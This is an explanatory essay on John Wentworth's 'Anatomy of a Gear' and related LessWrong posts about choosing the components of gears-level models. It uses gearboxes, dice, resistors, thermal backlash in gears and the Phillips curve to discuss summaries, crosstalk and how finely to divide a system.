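# "Anatomy of a Gear": John Wentworth on choosing the components of a model

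## What a gears-level model is and what question the post answers

"Anatomy of a Gear" is an essay about how to choose the parts of a model, and its main example is a gearbox. Someone who explains how a gearbox works nearly always describes a set of gears. They could instead treat the whole box as one object that converts a crank's motion into a wheel's, or describe every atom of metal inside. The question is why they stop at gears. Anyone who explains a cell, a company or a computer program by its parts faces the same choice, because the parts have parts of their own and the explanation has to stop somewhere.

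John Wentworth researches AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. He published the essay "Anatomy of a Gear" on 16 November 2020 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence.

Wentworth assumed his readers knew the term "gears-level model", which LessWrong's readers had used for three years. A gears-level model describes what is inside a system and how the parts affect one another, so looking inside the system could prove the model wrong. Its opposite is a black-box model, which relates inputs to outputs without describing what is inside.

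### Valentine's three tests

The term goes back to Valentine's *Gears in understanding* (2017). Valentine wrote it out of work at the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, where people already spoke of models as more or less "Gears-like". The word stood for how tightly the variables of a model constrain one another. Valentine treats this as a property of the model and not of the thing modelled, much as smudged lines are a fault in a road map however accurate the survey behind it. The post gives three tests for it:

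1. If the model makes a prediction and the prediction fails, how much else can one infer from the failure?
2. How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but that one of its variables has a different value?
3. Could someone who knew that the model was accurate, but had forgotten the value of one variable, work that value out again?

Valentine's example is an opaque box with one gear showing on the left and another on the right. When someone turns the left gear counterclockwise, an observer who can't see inside doesn't know which way the right gear will turn, and the observer's model does badly on all three tests. Watching the right gear turn reveals at most whether the number of gears is odd or even, since neighbours in a chain of meshed gears turn in opposite directions. Then Joe looks inside and reports that the right gear will turn clockwise. His report is decent evidence,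 and it becomes stronger if others look and agree.

Once the lid is removed, the observer can see the chain of gears, which implies that the right gear will turn counterclockwise. Under the second test, the observer cannot believe both Joe and the model. However many people agree with Joe, either they are all wrong or the model is. Under the first test, if the right gear does turn clockwise, the mistake must be in one of a few places. For example, the second gear might slide up a vertical track instead of rotating. An observer who forgot which way the right gear turns could also work it out by following the chain.

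One reader took the first test to be the ordinary requirement that a belief should affect what one expects. Valentine replied in the comments that the test is stricter, using an example with invented words. Suppose someone claims that all blergs are fizzles, and then a blerg turns up that is not a fizzle. The claim is false, but nothing else follows. Now suppose the claim was that all blergs are fizzles because all blergs eat snargles and anything that eats snargles becomes a fizzle. This leads to the same prediction about blergs, but the same discovery now also shows that either some blergs do not eat snargles or some snargle-eaters do not become fizzles, even if no one can observe a snargle.

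The post gives a similar example from arithmetic. A pupil who adds 25 and 18 and carries the 1 because the teacher said to gets the same answers as a pupil who knows that the 1 stands for a ten. But the first pupil can easily imagine a world in which people never carry and still get the right sums, and would not rediscover carrying after forgetting it.

Under the heading "Gears-ness is not the same as goodness", Valentine warns that a tightly connected model can be false and that a loosely connected one can still be worth using. Most of the models people have of one another are loosely connected. For example, Valentine chose a book as a present for a parent using a model that could have explained her disliking it nearly as well as her liking it. Valentine objects to pressure in circles that care about rationality to keep quiet about models that lack gears, and asks only that people notice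 where the gears are missing.

Valentine's post does not define the property that its tests check for. When a reader said they were confused about what the property was, Valentine replied "Honestly, so am I", and granted elsewhere in the thread that the third test might be redundant.

### Two boxes that behave alike

Wentworth gave something closer to a definition in *Gears vs Behavior* (2019). He had told someone that their model had no gears, expecting this to be obvious, but they did not know what was supposed to be missing.

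The post imagines a forecasting contest in which contestants receive hundreds of thousands of measurements of a crank and a wheel connected by a closed gearbox. The winning entry combines several machine-learning models and predicts the wheel's rotation very well. Wentworth then draws two gearboxes, one with three gears and one with five, that behave identically from the outside. This is easy to arrange in a simple chain, because with any odd number of gears the last turns the same way as the first, and the gears in between don't affect the speed ratio. The winning entry fits both boxes equally well, so opening the box and counting the gears wouldn't show whether it is right. But a model that specifies three gears could predict every motion of the wheel correctly and still turn out to be false when the box is opened.

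Wentworth calls a model gears-level if it makes falsifiable predictions about a system's internals, separate from its predictions about outward behaviour. Nobody can therefore learn all of such a model from inputs and outputs alone, because the two boxes generate the same data.

A modeller can learn some of what is inside the box by watching its inputs and outputs. If the wheel's rotation depends only on what the crank is doing now, the box probably contains no flywheel, or at most a small or disconnected one. But more often the modeller needs what Wentworth calls a side channel, which is any information about the inside that doesn't come from watching inputs and outputs. The simplest example is lifting the lid and looking.

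His fuller example concerns dice. In the mid-nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small but statistically significant biases. A table of how often each face came up would be a black-box model that predicts further rolls quite well. In a 1979 paper, the physicist E. T. Jaynes instead reasoned about how dice are made. He guessed that the last cut in making the cube would be the hardest to get even, leaving one axis slightly longer or shorter than the other two. He also reasoned that each pip removes a little material, so faces with many pips are lighter and should land upwards slightly more often. When he checked these guesses against Wolf's data, the pips and a slightly short axis between the 3 and 4 faces of the white die accounted for all of the bias.

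Anyone who found Wolf's die could now measure it with calipers. That measurement is the side channel, since it provides evidence about the model without more rolls. Wentworth notes that Jaynes's model gives only part of the die's structure, because it implies that the 3–4 axis differs from the other two but not by how much.

Side channels matter most when data on a system's behaviour are scarce. Knowing the system's internals also helps when conditions change, though that claim needs its own discussion. Wentworth grants that a model with no gears can predict very well when data are plentiful and conditions stay the same.

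### Whether gears come in degrees

Valentine had described a spectrum from unconnected facts to an axiomatic system in which everything follows from everything else. A child's model of its mother falls somewhere between, much further toward the axiomatic end than a stranger's model of her.

Wentworth disagreed, and explained why in November 2019 in a discussion under his post *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019). A commenter had argued for a sliding scale between gears-level models and black boxes. In the commenter's example, someone who finds by experiment an equation for how a weighted wheel behaves under many settings has more gears than someone who has found one setting that works, but the physical laws behind the equation are still a black box to the first person. The commenter argued that all models rest on something unexplained, so all of them are black boxes to some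 extent.

Wentworth replied that every model has a lowest level of unanalysed pieces, and that the number of those pieces is what matters. A gears-level model has more than one, even though each is itself a black box, while a black-box model has only one. The post's example was a maze. Most people solve mazes by trying paths and backing out of dead ends, which works on any maze and requires no knowledge of the particular one. But someone might notice a chain of walls with a single opening that cuts the maze into two halves, so that any route from one half to the other must use that opening. They still know nothing about the inside of either half, but Wentworth considers the insight fully gears-level because it concerns the structure of this particular maze.

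Wentworth concluded that averaging the outputs of several gears-level models produces a black-box model, because its top level is an average rather than a set of parts. He also offered a softer version, in which "gears" and "black box" describe each level of a model rather than the whole model.

Another commenter replied that on this account nearly anything except a look-up table would count as gears-level, so people would still want to discuss how gears-like a model is. This seems right for the usual case of comparing two models that both have parts. Wentworth's claim was about the first division, and it is compatible with adding gears or dividing them more finely. He and Valentine were also measuring somewhat different things, since a model with two loosely connected parts counts as gears-level for Wentworth but is still low on Valentine's spectrum.

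### Every gear is a black box

The argument about degree had raised the harder problem of how to choose a model's parts. Wentworth conceded in passing that there is "some freedom" in where the lowest level lies, so a modeller may treat a gear as a single piece or go down to atoms. His definition only separates models with parts from models without them.

Changing the term would not have helped either. In December 2021 a LessWrong user asked *Is “gears-level” just a synonym for “mechanistic”?* and suggested that, if it was, the forum should switch to the more widely known word. Others proposed "reductionist", "causal" and "white box". Several objections were about tone, since "mechanistic" suggests to many people that living things are mere machines. The better objections were about meaning. Suppose someone claims to have proved that P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science. One person believes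 it because an expert does, and another because they have checked the proof. The second person has a gears-level understanding, but no causes are involved, so "causal" is the wrong word. Or suppose an inventor presents a perpetual motion machine. A critic who rejects it because energy is conserved has a rigorous argument, but the argument applies to every such machine and does not locate the fault in this one. Another participant thought that "mechanistic" could describe a model that is just one neat equation with no moving parts. The thread reached no agreement, and LessWrong's *Gears-Level* page, last edited in October 2025, still gives both Valentine's three tests and Wentworth's 2019 definition.

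In the same 2021 thread, a participant raised a sharper form of the old objection. A gear in a drawing of a gearbox might be a lump of matter obeying quantum mechanics, a data structure in a program, or a body in an imaginary universe where classical mechanics is true. The drawing is no worse for leaving this open. So a good gears-level model contains black boxes, and the participant concluded that the definition would need some account of which internal details are relevant. They doubted that a human being could compute this.

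Philosophers of science had run into the same difficulty with the word "mechanistic". A group known as the new mechanists hold that to explain a biological phenomenon is to describe the organised parts whose interactions produce it. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects that far too many models meet this condition. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitter at one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other. The textbook explanation describes receptors, membrane channels and the flow of ions. But one could also cut the neuron into four equal lengths and report truthfully that a change in the first alters the second, and so on to the last. Franklin-Hall calls this a carving error. Or one could describe the whole process atom by atom, which she calls a zooming error. Both models have parts and get the causes right, but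 no working biologist would accept either as the explanation. The new mechanists do require that a model carve a system at its joints and describe it at the right level, but she argues that they have not worked out what these requirements mean.

Wentworth's 2019 definition is open to the same complaint. The quarter-neuron model and the atomic model both make claims about the inside of the cell that an experiment could refute, so both count as gears-level models under that definition. "Anatomy of a Gear" addresses this gap by asking what makes a good lowest-level component. Its answer is, roughly, a chunk of the system whose effect on everything far away can be summarized in a few numbers. This answer, published a year earlier, is also an account of relevance of the kind requested in the 2021 objection.

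### Two definitions

In an assessment of "Gears vs Behavior" written on 26 December 2020, during LessWrong's review of 2019 posts, Wentworth sorted four of his posts by the definition each relied on. Two treat a gears-level model as one that is not a black box. "Gears vs Behavior" sets out that definition, and "Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments" explains why anyone should want such a model. The other two treat gears as low-dimensional summaries, which take few independent numbers to describe compared with the detail they replace. "Anatomy of a Gear" gives this second definition, and "Everyday Lessons from High-Dimensional Optimization" (June 2020) explains why it matters.

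Wentworth still thought the first definition was basically correct, and he thought it explained why Valentine's three tests go together. A model with internal structure lets its user fill in a missing value from the others, and when the model fails, the failure has consequences for the rest of the structure. In Wentworth's view, Valentine had identified a cluster of models without explaining why it existed. Another reviewer ranked the two posts differently, finding the 2019 post simpler and easier to give to a newcomer but thinking that Valentine's gave a better understanding to a reader who had absorbed both.

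By the end of 2020, though, Wentworth preferred the second definition. He observed that the first is a black-box definition of gears-level models, because it sorts models by the questions they can answer. The second describes how such models are built, so it gives a modeller a reason to divide a system one way rather than another.

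## How to test whether a component makes a good gear

"Anatomy of a Gear" argues from examples and doesn't lay out a procedure. But its definition, together with what Wentworth wrote about abstraction earlier in 2020, gives a modeller enough to test a candidate component:

1. Fix the questions that the model has to answer, and how accurate the answers must be.
2. Pick a chunk of the system as the candidate.
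3. Decide what counts as far away from it. This may mean distant in space, later in time, or many steps along a chain of causes. The test ignores anything closer.
4. Find out which facts about the chunk help to predict the things far away that the questions concern.
5. Count how many independent numbers it takes to state those facts. These numbers are the chunk's summary.
6. Hold the summary fixed, vary everything else inside the chunk, and see whether anything far away changes.

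The chunk passes if its summary is short and varying the rest of the inside changes nothing far away.

### The physical gear

Suppose we want to know how the parts of a gearbox turn, and the candidate component is a steel gear weighing 100 grams. The gear contains about 10^24 atoms, and each atom's velocity takes three numbers to describe, so a full description of their motion at one instant would take about 3 × 10^24 numbers. In this example, "far away" means the other gears, except for the teeth touching this one, because the details of one surface affect the other where two teeth press together.

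The atoms in a small patch of the gear vibrate, and each atom's vibration is related to its neighbours'. This relation fades over a short distance, so the exact motion of one atom gives almost no information about an atom in the next gear. Averaging over the patch cancels most of the vibration and leaves the speed at which the turning gear carries the patch around. Dividing that speed by the patch's distance from the axle gives the gear's rotation speed. Since the gear is rigid, every other patch shares that rotation, and since the teeth mesh, it also fixes the rotation of the neighbouring gears and so the average motion of every patch in them. Wentworth calls this an "information bottleneck", meaning that one number carries all the information that the huge number of atoms in one patch can give about the huge number in a distant patch.

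The post gives no figures, so this estimate is not Wentworth's. In iron at room temperature, each atom's velocity along any one axis varies by about 200 m/s. If the atoms moved independently, the error in their average velocity would shrink with the square root of their number. Averaging over a patch of 10^12 atoms, a cube about 2 micrometres wide, would then give the patch's speed to within about 200 / 10^6 = 0.0002 m/s. The rim of a gear 10 centimetres across that turns once a second moves at about 0.3 m/s, so this error is less than 0.1% of its speed. A patch of 100 atoms would give the speed only to within about 20 m/s, which is useless for a gear this slow. Wentworth later described reading a gear's rotation from patches of about a hundred atoms, but that would take a great many readings for this gear.

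The independence assumption leaves out the forces between atoms. This matters less for heat than one might expect, because in classical physics the velocities of the atoms in a body at a uniform temperature are statistically independent at any one instant, even though their positions are not. It matters more for vibrations that move a whole patch together, such as those set off by meshing teeth. A patch that shakes by one micrometre either way, a thousand times a second, reaches a speed of about 0.006 m/s, thirty times the error calculated above. Averaging over more atoms in the patch doesn't remove this motion, but averaging over a longer time does.

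The last step is to imagine shuffling the vibrations among the gear's atoms while the gear keeps turning at the same speed. The other gears would turn exactly as before, so for questions about rotation, one number can replace all 3n.

### The condition in symbols

Wentworth had already written this condition as an equation in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020). If f is the function that computes the summary from the chunk, then

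P(far | chunk) = P(far | f(chunk))

The left side is the probability of each possible state of the things far away, for someone who knows everything about the chunk. The right side is the same probability for someone who knows only the summary. Both people average over whatever lies close to the chunk. If the two probabilities are equal, the extra knowledge doesn't help to predict the things far away. For example, an astronomer who predicts the sun's path treats another star as a point, because at that distance only its total mass and the location of its centre of mass make a difference. The astronomer can work out the effect of one lump of the star's matter without knowing how the rest is arranged.

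The summary also has to be short, since a copy of every detail of the chunk would satisfy the equation. One way to count the numbers it needs is to measure the chunk and the distant things many times and compute how strongly they vary together. A standard calculation then splits the shared variation into independent patterns and gives the strength of each. The slides for Wentworth's talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* list these strengths for an unnamed system: about 598,000, then 121, then 0.19, and less after that. The first is nearly 5,000 times the second, so a single number would capture almost all of the shared variation. But this method detects only straight-line relationships. Applied to the velocities of atoms, it would miss temperature, which depends on how widely the velocities scatter and not on their average.

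The equation is about prediction. Someone who wants to change the system needs a causal version, in which any two settings of the chunk with the same summary have the same effects far away. Wentworth's example is a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. If only the choice of highway and the time the driver reaches it affect the Los Angeles end of the trip, the driver can plan to be on the highway by noon and choose the streets later.

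A modeller can test the causal version directly by holding a chunk's summary fixed and varying its internal state, but almost every chunk will fail if the modeller tries every possible internal state. For example, fluid models divide the fluid into small cells and track averages for each. They would go wrong if someone pushed all the molecules in a cell into one corner, even with the averages unchanged. Wentworth suggests drawing the internal states at random from those compatible with the summary, so that such unusual arrangements hardly ever come up.

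This is reasonable for fluids but riskier where someone might produce the freak arrangement on purpose. A reader of the 2020 post asked about row hammer, a fault in computer memory. Programmers treat each memory cell as holding a 0 or a 1 and ignore the charge that stores it. But a program that repeatedly reads one row of cells can disturb the charge in the next row and flip its bits. This is crosstalk, influence between components that bypasses their summaries. Random trials would seldom reveal it, but attackers look for it. Two rows that are unrelated in the program may also be neighbours on the chip, so the programmer's notion of "far away" was wrong for this purpose.

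### Components that people design to pass

Electronic parts are designed to come close to passing the test. The voltage across a resistor equals its resistance times the current through it, so once an engineer knows the resistance, one variable describes the resistor's effect on the circuit. The engineer can turn the resistor upside down, spin it or warm it slightly without changing how the rest of the circuit behaves. Designers also try to prevent crosstalk, so that a nearby magnet makes no difference.

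Even so, a resistor passes the test only within limits. A resistor made of coiled wire also opposes changes in current, so an engineer working with rapidly changing signals has to add a number for that effect. If the signal changes appreciably in the time it takes to cross the resistor, no single current describes the whole resistor, and the engineer has to divide it into sections along its length.

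Software functions have sharper boundaries. If a programmer replaces one sorting method with another that outputs the same list, the results elsewhere in the program stay the same. A function has no blurred neighbourhood, so everything outside it counts as far away. Even a list of a million entries is short compared with all the intermediate values that the sorting produces. The function fails the test if the question is how long the program takes to run, because two sorting methods with identical outputs can differ greatly in speed.

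Wentworth extends the idea to companies and bodily organs. A company's summary is its catalogue of products. Hundreds of people and machines help make a pencil, but its user needs to know only how to write with it. A kidney or liver contains many specialised types of cell in elaborate structures, but it affects the rest of the body mainly through the levels of certain hormones, metabolites or cells that it regulates.

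Wentworth doesn't count the numbers involved in these two cases, and they are less well supported than the resistor example. Two companies with the same catalogue can differ in how close they are to bankruptcy, and that difference will eventually matter to a customer who depends on deliveries next year. Nobody designed the kidney to have a simple interface, so a physiologist would have to check each organ for crosstalk.

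### Three repairs for a chunk that fails

When a chunk fails, the modeller can add numbers to its summary, cut it into smaller chunks, or narrow the questions.

Chemists describe a well-mixed solution by a few concentrations, along with temperature and sometimes pressure. Given those concentrations, the exact positions of the molecules in one part of the flask don't help predict positions in another part later on. A vessel of oil floating on water has the same average concentrations as one that has just been shaken, but a sample from the top is pure oil in the first and a mixture in the second, so the vessel as a whole doesn't make a good gear. The usual fix is to divide it into smaller chunks, in this case one for each layer, and give each its own concentrations. A dye spreading through still water needs many small patches, since its concentration changes gradually from place to place. A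 modeller who only wants to know how much oil the vessel holds can keep it as one chunk.

Rigid objects such as plates, pencils and hammers easily pass the test for questions about motion. Three numbers give an object's position, three give its orientation, and six more describe how these are changing. Wentworth suggests that this is why people see such things as single objects. But a saucepan described by these twelve numbers fails the test for questions about sound. If two identical saucepans hang side by side and someone has just struck one, their numbers are nearly the same except for position, yet a listener across the room hears only the struck pan. The simplest fix is to add numbers for the pitch, strength and rate of decay of the main vibrations.

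Cloth isn't a good gear even for questions about motion, because twelve numbers can't describe how it folds. A modeller can divide it into small pieces or keep it whole and ask narrower questions, such as what it is made of. A thread from one corner is good evidence of what the opposite corner is made of. A rope running over a pulley behaves simply enough to keep as one component.

Wentworth's example of a failure in economics is a preindustrial smith who buys iron. Without reliable standards, iron could vary greatly in composition and quality between suppliers, or from one supplier over time, so the word "iron" and the price didn't adequately summarize what the smith was getting. The smith had to learn a good deal about how each supplier made the metal or accept inconsistent results. The natural fix is to add more summary numbers, such as the carbon content, but a smith who couldn't measure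 carbon would have had to follow the stages of the supplier's process instead, which amounts to using smaller chunks. Later standards made suppliers more consistent, so buyers didn't need a more detailed model.

Narrowing the questions is the easiest repair to make and the easiest to abuse. A modeller who chooses the questions after seeing which ones the model answers can make any chunk pass. Wentworth noticed this problem in his own work on abstraction, which is why he relies on distance. A rule such as "anything in the other gears" picks out a broad class of questions before anyone checks the answers.

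An interest in fine detail doesn't always call for a longer summary either. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) recounts suggesting to Wentworth that pressure would stop being a useful abstraction for someone who cared about the exact position of one gas particle. Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume would still be the right summary for predicting that position from much earlier data on the same gas. Knowing more about the earlier positions wouldn't help, because collisions destroy that information. The saucepan is different because its vibrations do reach the listener.

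### Where temperature fits

At the end of the post, Wentworth admitted that some of his examples hid subtleties, and he asked readers how temperature fits into the gearbox. One reader answered that temperature is a single value that summarizes a vast number of energy exchanges between particles, and is enough to predict whether something will melt or freeze. Wentworth called this a "solid answer". It explains why temperature is a good summary, but not how Wentworth could explain the gearbox without it.

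The average of the 3n velocities gives the rotation speed, and the scatter around that average gives the temperature. On the assumptions of the earlier estimate, we could determine the temperature to within about 0.0002 °C from a patch of 10^12 atoms. We would also learn something about the other gears. Heat passes between gears through the teeth, the oil and the air, so if one gear is hot, the next is probably hot too, with its atoms vibrating harder. The post is therefore not quite right that only the average motion of a patch tells us much about atoms in other gears. *The Telephone Theorem*, a later post by Wentworth, fits this correction. It argues that in a box of gas, only quantities such as energy, volume and the number of molecules contain information relevant to long-term predictions, and temperature is closely tied to energy.

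Temperature doesn't matter for questions about how gears rotate in normal running. The numbers of teeth determine the ratio between the gears' speeds, and warming a gear doesn't change how many teeth it has.

A gear needs a second summary number, its temperature, when the question concerns heat, expansion or jamming. Gears need a small clearance between their teeth, called backlash, which shrinks as the metal expands. In *Influence of Thermal Distortion on Spur Gear Tooth Contact* (2019), Larrañaga, Ulacia and colleagues simulated steel gears running at 90 to 160 °C. Heating a pair from 20 to 140 °C reduced the backlash by 0.0527 degrees of rotation, a little under 0.05 millimetres at the teeth. They intended such results to help designers leave enough backlash to avoid jamming.

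A single temperature for the whole gearbox may still not be enough. When there is little oil, the smaller gear of a pair can run 20 to 30 °C hotter than the larger one. Larrañaga and colleagues therefore modelled the temperature of each gear separately, and divided each gear into concentric rings because the temperature may also vary within it. Engineers' rule of thumb is that a single temperature is good enough for a body if the resistance to heat flow inside it is less than about a tenth of the resistance at its surface.

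The importance of a temperature difference also depends on the load. In the same simulations, a difference of 30 °C between the two gears changed the bending stress at the base of the teeth by up to 30% at a low torque, but by about 5% at five times that torque. A modeller who tested the summary only on heavily loaded gears could wrongly conclude that the temperature difference was negligible.

Arana, Larrañaga and colleagues, in *Quasi-Static Transmission Error Behavior Under the Composite Effect of Temperature and Load* (2021), measured backlash on a test rig as they heated the oil. After they removed the effect of the housing, the backlash fell roughly in a straight line and stayed close to their predictions up to about 100 °C. The housing matters because it expands as well, which moves the gears apart and increases the backlash. A model of jamming therefore has to include the housing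 as another component with its own temperature, though a model of rotation can leave it out.

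## How far to divide a system, and when the work pays

The test for a good gear explains why a model of a gearbox should stop well above the level of atoms. A commenter on *Anatomy of a Gear* pointed out that the test doesn't explain why the model should divide the box at all. A closed gearbox also has a short summary, because only the speed of its wheel affects the machinery outside. The post's opening drawing showed blue boxes as another way to divide the mechanism, and the commenter asked how to choose between the boxes and the gears.

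In response, Wentworth gave two reasons for dividing further. The first is that trial and error works well when only a few things can vary and badly when many can. Dividing a system lets someone use trial and error on one part at a time and then work out how the parts affect each other.

The second is that a divided model can remain useful after the system changes. Suppose someone breaks the middle gear with a hammer. A modeller who knows only how the wheel responds to the crank has to start again, but one who knows the gears still knows how the handle drives the upper two and how the lower two drive the wheel. Wentworth added that the choice between gears and blue boxes makes little difference in a gearbox this simple but matters more in complex systems.

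Both reasons come from this reply and Wentworth's other posts. They are not part of the post's definition of a gear, and they need their own evidence.

### Searching one part at a time

Wentworth had made the argument about search in June 2020, in "Everyday Lessons from High-Dimensional Optimization". Even a small footbridge has thousands of features a designer could change. With two options for each of n features, there are 2^n possible designs, so trying complete designs at random is hopeless. A better method is to change something, keep the change if it helps, and otherwise try something else. The bacterium *E. coli* finds food roughly this way, and it succeeds because a puddle has only three dimensions.

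To estimate the wasted effort in more dimensions, Wentworth imagined a slope on which one of n directions leads downhill and the rest are level. Someone who takes one step in each direction takes n steps, of which one is useful. This wastes half the effort in two dimensions and 99.9% in a thousand. If one strut of a bridge fails under load, a designer using this method would alter hundreds or thousands of sound struts before reaching it. An engineer who can see which strut fails will change that one, but must first think of the bridge as a set of struts.

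A commenter noticed that the bacterium and the bridge designer use different methods. The designer changes one feature at a time, whereas a bacterium swimming in a random direction moves a little along every axis at once. The diagonal from (0, 0, ..., 0) to (1, 1, ..., 1) has length √n and covers one unit along the axis that matters, so about 1/√n of the effort is useful. In a thousand dimensions that is about 3%, compared with 0.1% when changing one axis at a time.

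Wentworth agreed with the calculation and said he had cut it from a draft because real problems with many dimensions rarely have a meaningful measure of distance that applies to all of them. A bacterium's effort depends on how far it swims, but the thickness of a strut, the strength of its steel and the number of its rivets have no common scale, so a step of "one unit" in a random direction could be an enormous change in one and a negligible change in another. He admitted he hadn't worked this out formally. The waste grows with the number of dimensions under either formula, though much more slowly under the commenter's.

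A cleaner example came up in the same discussion. Suppose a program has n inputs and takes m steps to run, and we want to know how its output responds to a small change in each input. Treating the program as a black box means running it again for every input, which takes about m × n steps. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, works backwards through the program's intermediate steps and finds all n answers in about m steps.

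Wentworth didn't calculate how much work dividing a system saves, but a small example shows it. A designer who wants the cheapest combination of 20 yes-or-no choices has 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations to test. Now suppose the choices form a chain of four groups of five, each group affects the next only through a single bit, and the total cost is the sum of the groups' costs. The first group has 2^5 = 32 settings to test. Each later group needs 64 tests, because the designer has to try its 32 settings with both values of the incoming bit. The total is 32 + 3 × 64 = 224 tests. The designer finds the cheapest overall design by working along the chain and keeping the cheapest way to produce each value of the outgoing bit.

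The saving depends on the summary being short. If every group passed on all the choices made so far, the last group would receive 15 bits and need 2^15 × 32 = 1,048,576 tests by itself, as many as the undivided design.

The same example gives a more definite answer to the commenter's question about where to stop. If one bit is enough at every boundary, the number of tests depends on the division as follows:

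| Division | Tests | Boundaries to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 group of 20 | 1,048,576 | 0 |
| 2 groups of 10 | 3,072 | 1 |
| 4 groups of 5 | 224 | 3 |
| 10 groups of 2 | 76 | 9 |
| 20 single choices | 78 | 19 |

The first cut saves nearly all of the search effort that can be saved, and the last one makes the search slightly longer. Each boundary is also a claim about the system that could be false. Wentworth noted in December 2020 that dividing a gearbox into two smaller ones requires some work to verify that there is no hidden crosstalk between them. So the designer should stop when checking the next boundary would take more work than the cut would save. In real systems that point often comes early, because smaller pieces may need longer summaries.

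Searching for a design without dividing the system can still be useful. One reader of the June post defended simulated annealing, a method that begins with very varied designs and gradually restricts itself to small changes. Wentworth agreed that such methods are reasonable for someone with an accurate simulator that takes little compute to run. But somebody has to build the simulator and define success, and both the simulator and the definition have to be right for every design the search might reach. Nobody can check every design, so getting them right requires understanding how the simulator works. Chip designers combine the two approaches by working out a circuit through reasoning about its parts, then having an optimizer look for a more efficient circuit that does the same thing.

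### When conditions change

The hammer is one example of a wider claim, that a model with the right parts keeps working after a distribution shift, a change that takes the system outside the conditions in which the model was built or tested. Wentworth gave two other examples in *Gears vs Behavior*. If all the data come from people turning the crank by hand, a purely statistical model has no basis for predicting what happens when someone attaches a motor. If the box has a switch that disconnects the gears, and nobody has ever thrown it, the data don't show what it does. Someone who has looked inside the box can predict the effects of both the motor and the switch.

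Wentworth's real-world example is the Phillips curve. The economist A. W. Phillips found in almost a century of data that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and vice versa. This seemed to mean that a government could keep unemployment low for good by accepting permanent inflation. But when central banks pursued more inflation in the 1970s, people came to expect it, and both inflation and unemployment were high for several years.

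Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had separately predicted that the relationship would break down, using simple models of how individuals decide. In Friedman's account, an unexpected rise in prices makes it profitable for employers to hire more workers, who accept the jobs because they mistake higher money wages for higher real wages. Once workers expect the inflation, they ask for wages that allow for it, and the extra jobs disappear while the inflation remains. In 1976 Robert Lucas made the criticism general, arguing against judging a policy by statistical relationships that could change as people respond to it.

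This is good evidence because the prediction came before the event. But it is a single famous success, so we can't infer much from it about how often models of individuals do better than statistical ones. A model of individual workers and employers would also have failed, as the curve did, if it had left out their expectations.

Wentworth described the underlying danger in *Science in a High-Dimensional World* (2021). In his example, early scientists measure how fast a sled slides down a slope. Once they fix about a dozen things, such as the weight of the sled and the angle of the slope, they get the same speed every time. They conclude that nothing else matters as long as those dozen stay fixed. But every run took place at roughly the same air pressure, so they can't know whether pressure matters.

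Wentworth answers that repeating the experiment elsewhere will catch many such accidents. A variable that stays the same in every laboratory probably also stays the same wherever people use sleds, so the result will hold until someone takes a sled into space. This argument is less reassuring for economic policy. For much of the period that Phillips studied, people had little reason to expect steady inflation. They gained a reason when governments pursued inflation, so using Phillips's result helped to destroy the conditions it depended on.

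### Where a gear stops being a gear

The same can happen to a gear. The ratio between two gears' speeds stays the same however fast they turn, so the model works at speeds far higher than hand cranking can reach. But a strong enough motor will shear off teeth, and then the rotation of one gear no longer determines the rotation of the next. A model that contains only tooth counts and speeds can't be used to predict this, because whether a tooth breaks depends on the stresses inside it.

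Reusing the rest of the model after the hammer blow also requires that the blow damaged only the middle gear. If it also bent a shaft or dropped a splinter between the lower gears, the damage spread in a way that the model leaves out. Row hammer, the memory fault discussed earlier, is the same kind of crosstalk. Manufacturers, rather than programmers, caused it by packing memory cells closer together, which made the cells less independent than the programmers' model assumed.

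How finely to divide a system therefore depends on how close it will run to its limits. Another commenter on *Anatomy of a Gear* said that a good mechanical engineer who puts a novel gear in something like a rocket engine will probably run it through finite element analysis, which divides the gear into many small pieces and calculates the stress or heat in each. The commenter concluded that the question is partly "what is the lowest-level component I can get away with". An engineer can model a familiar gear under a light load as one piece, but has to model a new gear with little margin in smaller pieces until they know where it would fail. After that, they may be able to treat it as one piece again, with a maximum load added to its summary.

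### Models as investments

This work takes time and money, and in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* Wentworth compares it to buying equipment. His example is the maze with a chain of walls that has only one opening. Finding the chain could easily take as long as solving the maze, so it's a waste of effort for someone who has to get through only once. But it shortens every later search, which helps someone who needs many routes through the same maze. If finding the chain takes ten minutes and saves two minutes per route, you recover the time after five routes.

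The business example is an online company that refinances car loans and wants more customers. It could run A/B tests, showing different advertisements or web pages to different people and keeping whichever version does better. This is cheap, uses standard software and leads directly to improvements. Or the company could buy anonymized credit records to study its customers. It might learn, for instance, that people with poor credit who take out a car loan usually either go bankrupt or greatly improve their credit score within two years. That takes more work, and someone still has to turn the finding into better marketing.

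Wentworth expects the A/B results to lose their value as audiences change, so the company has to keep repeating the tests. The results can mislead even when the audience stays the same, since judging advertisements by clicks may favor one that attracts people who will never refinance. He expects knowledge about borrowers to carry over to new advertising channels and to suggest ideas that nobody would have thought to test. He says a startup with six months of money left should choose the quick results of A/B tests, while a thousand-year-old vampire would care only about knowledge that lasts.

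Wentworth calls such knowledge "permanent", which is too strong for his own example. The finding about borrowers is a pattern in past records, like the Phillips curve, and a recession or a change in lending rules could end it. The finding would be more durable if the company knew why some borrowers recover and others don't.

He also cites an experiment in which people adjust weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a ramp. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, found that people could improve the wheel over successive "generations" without understanding it. When participants passed on written theories, the theories were mostly too simple and narrowed what the next person tried. Wentworth's comparison leaves out the possibility that a wrong model of the parts can make people search worse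 than they would with no model.

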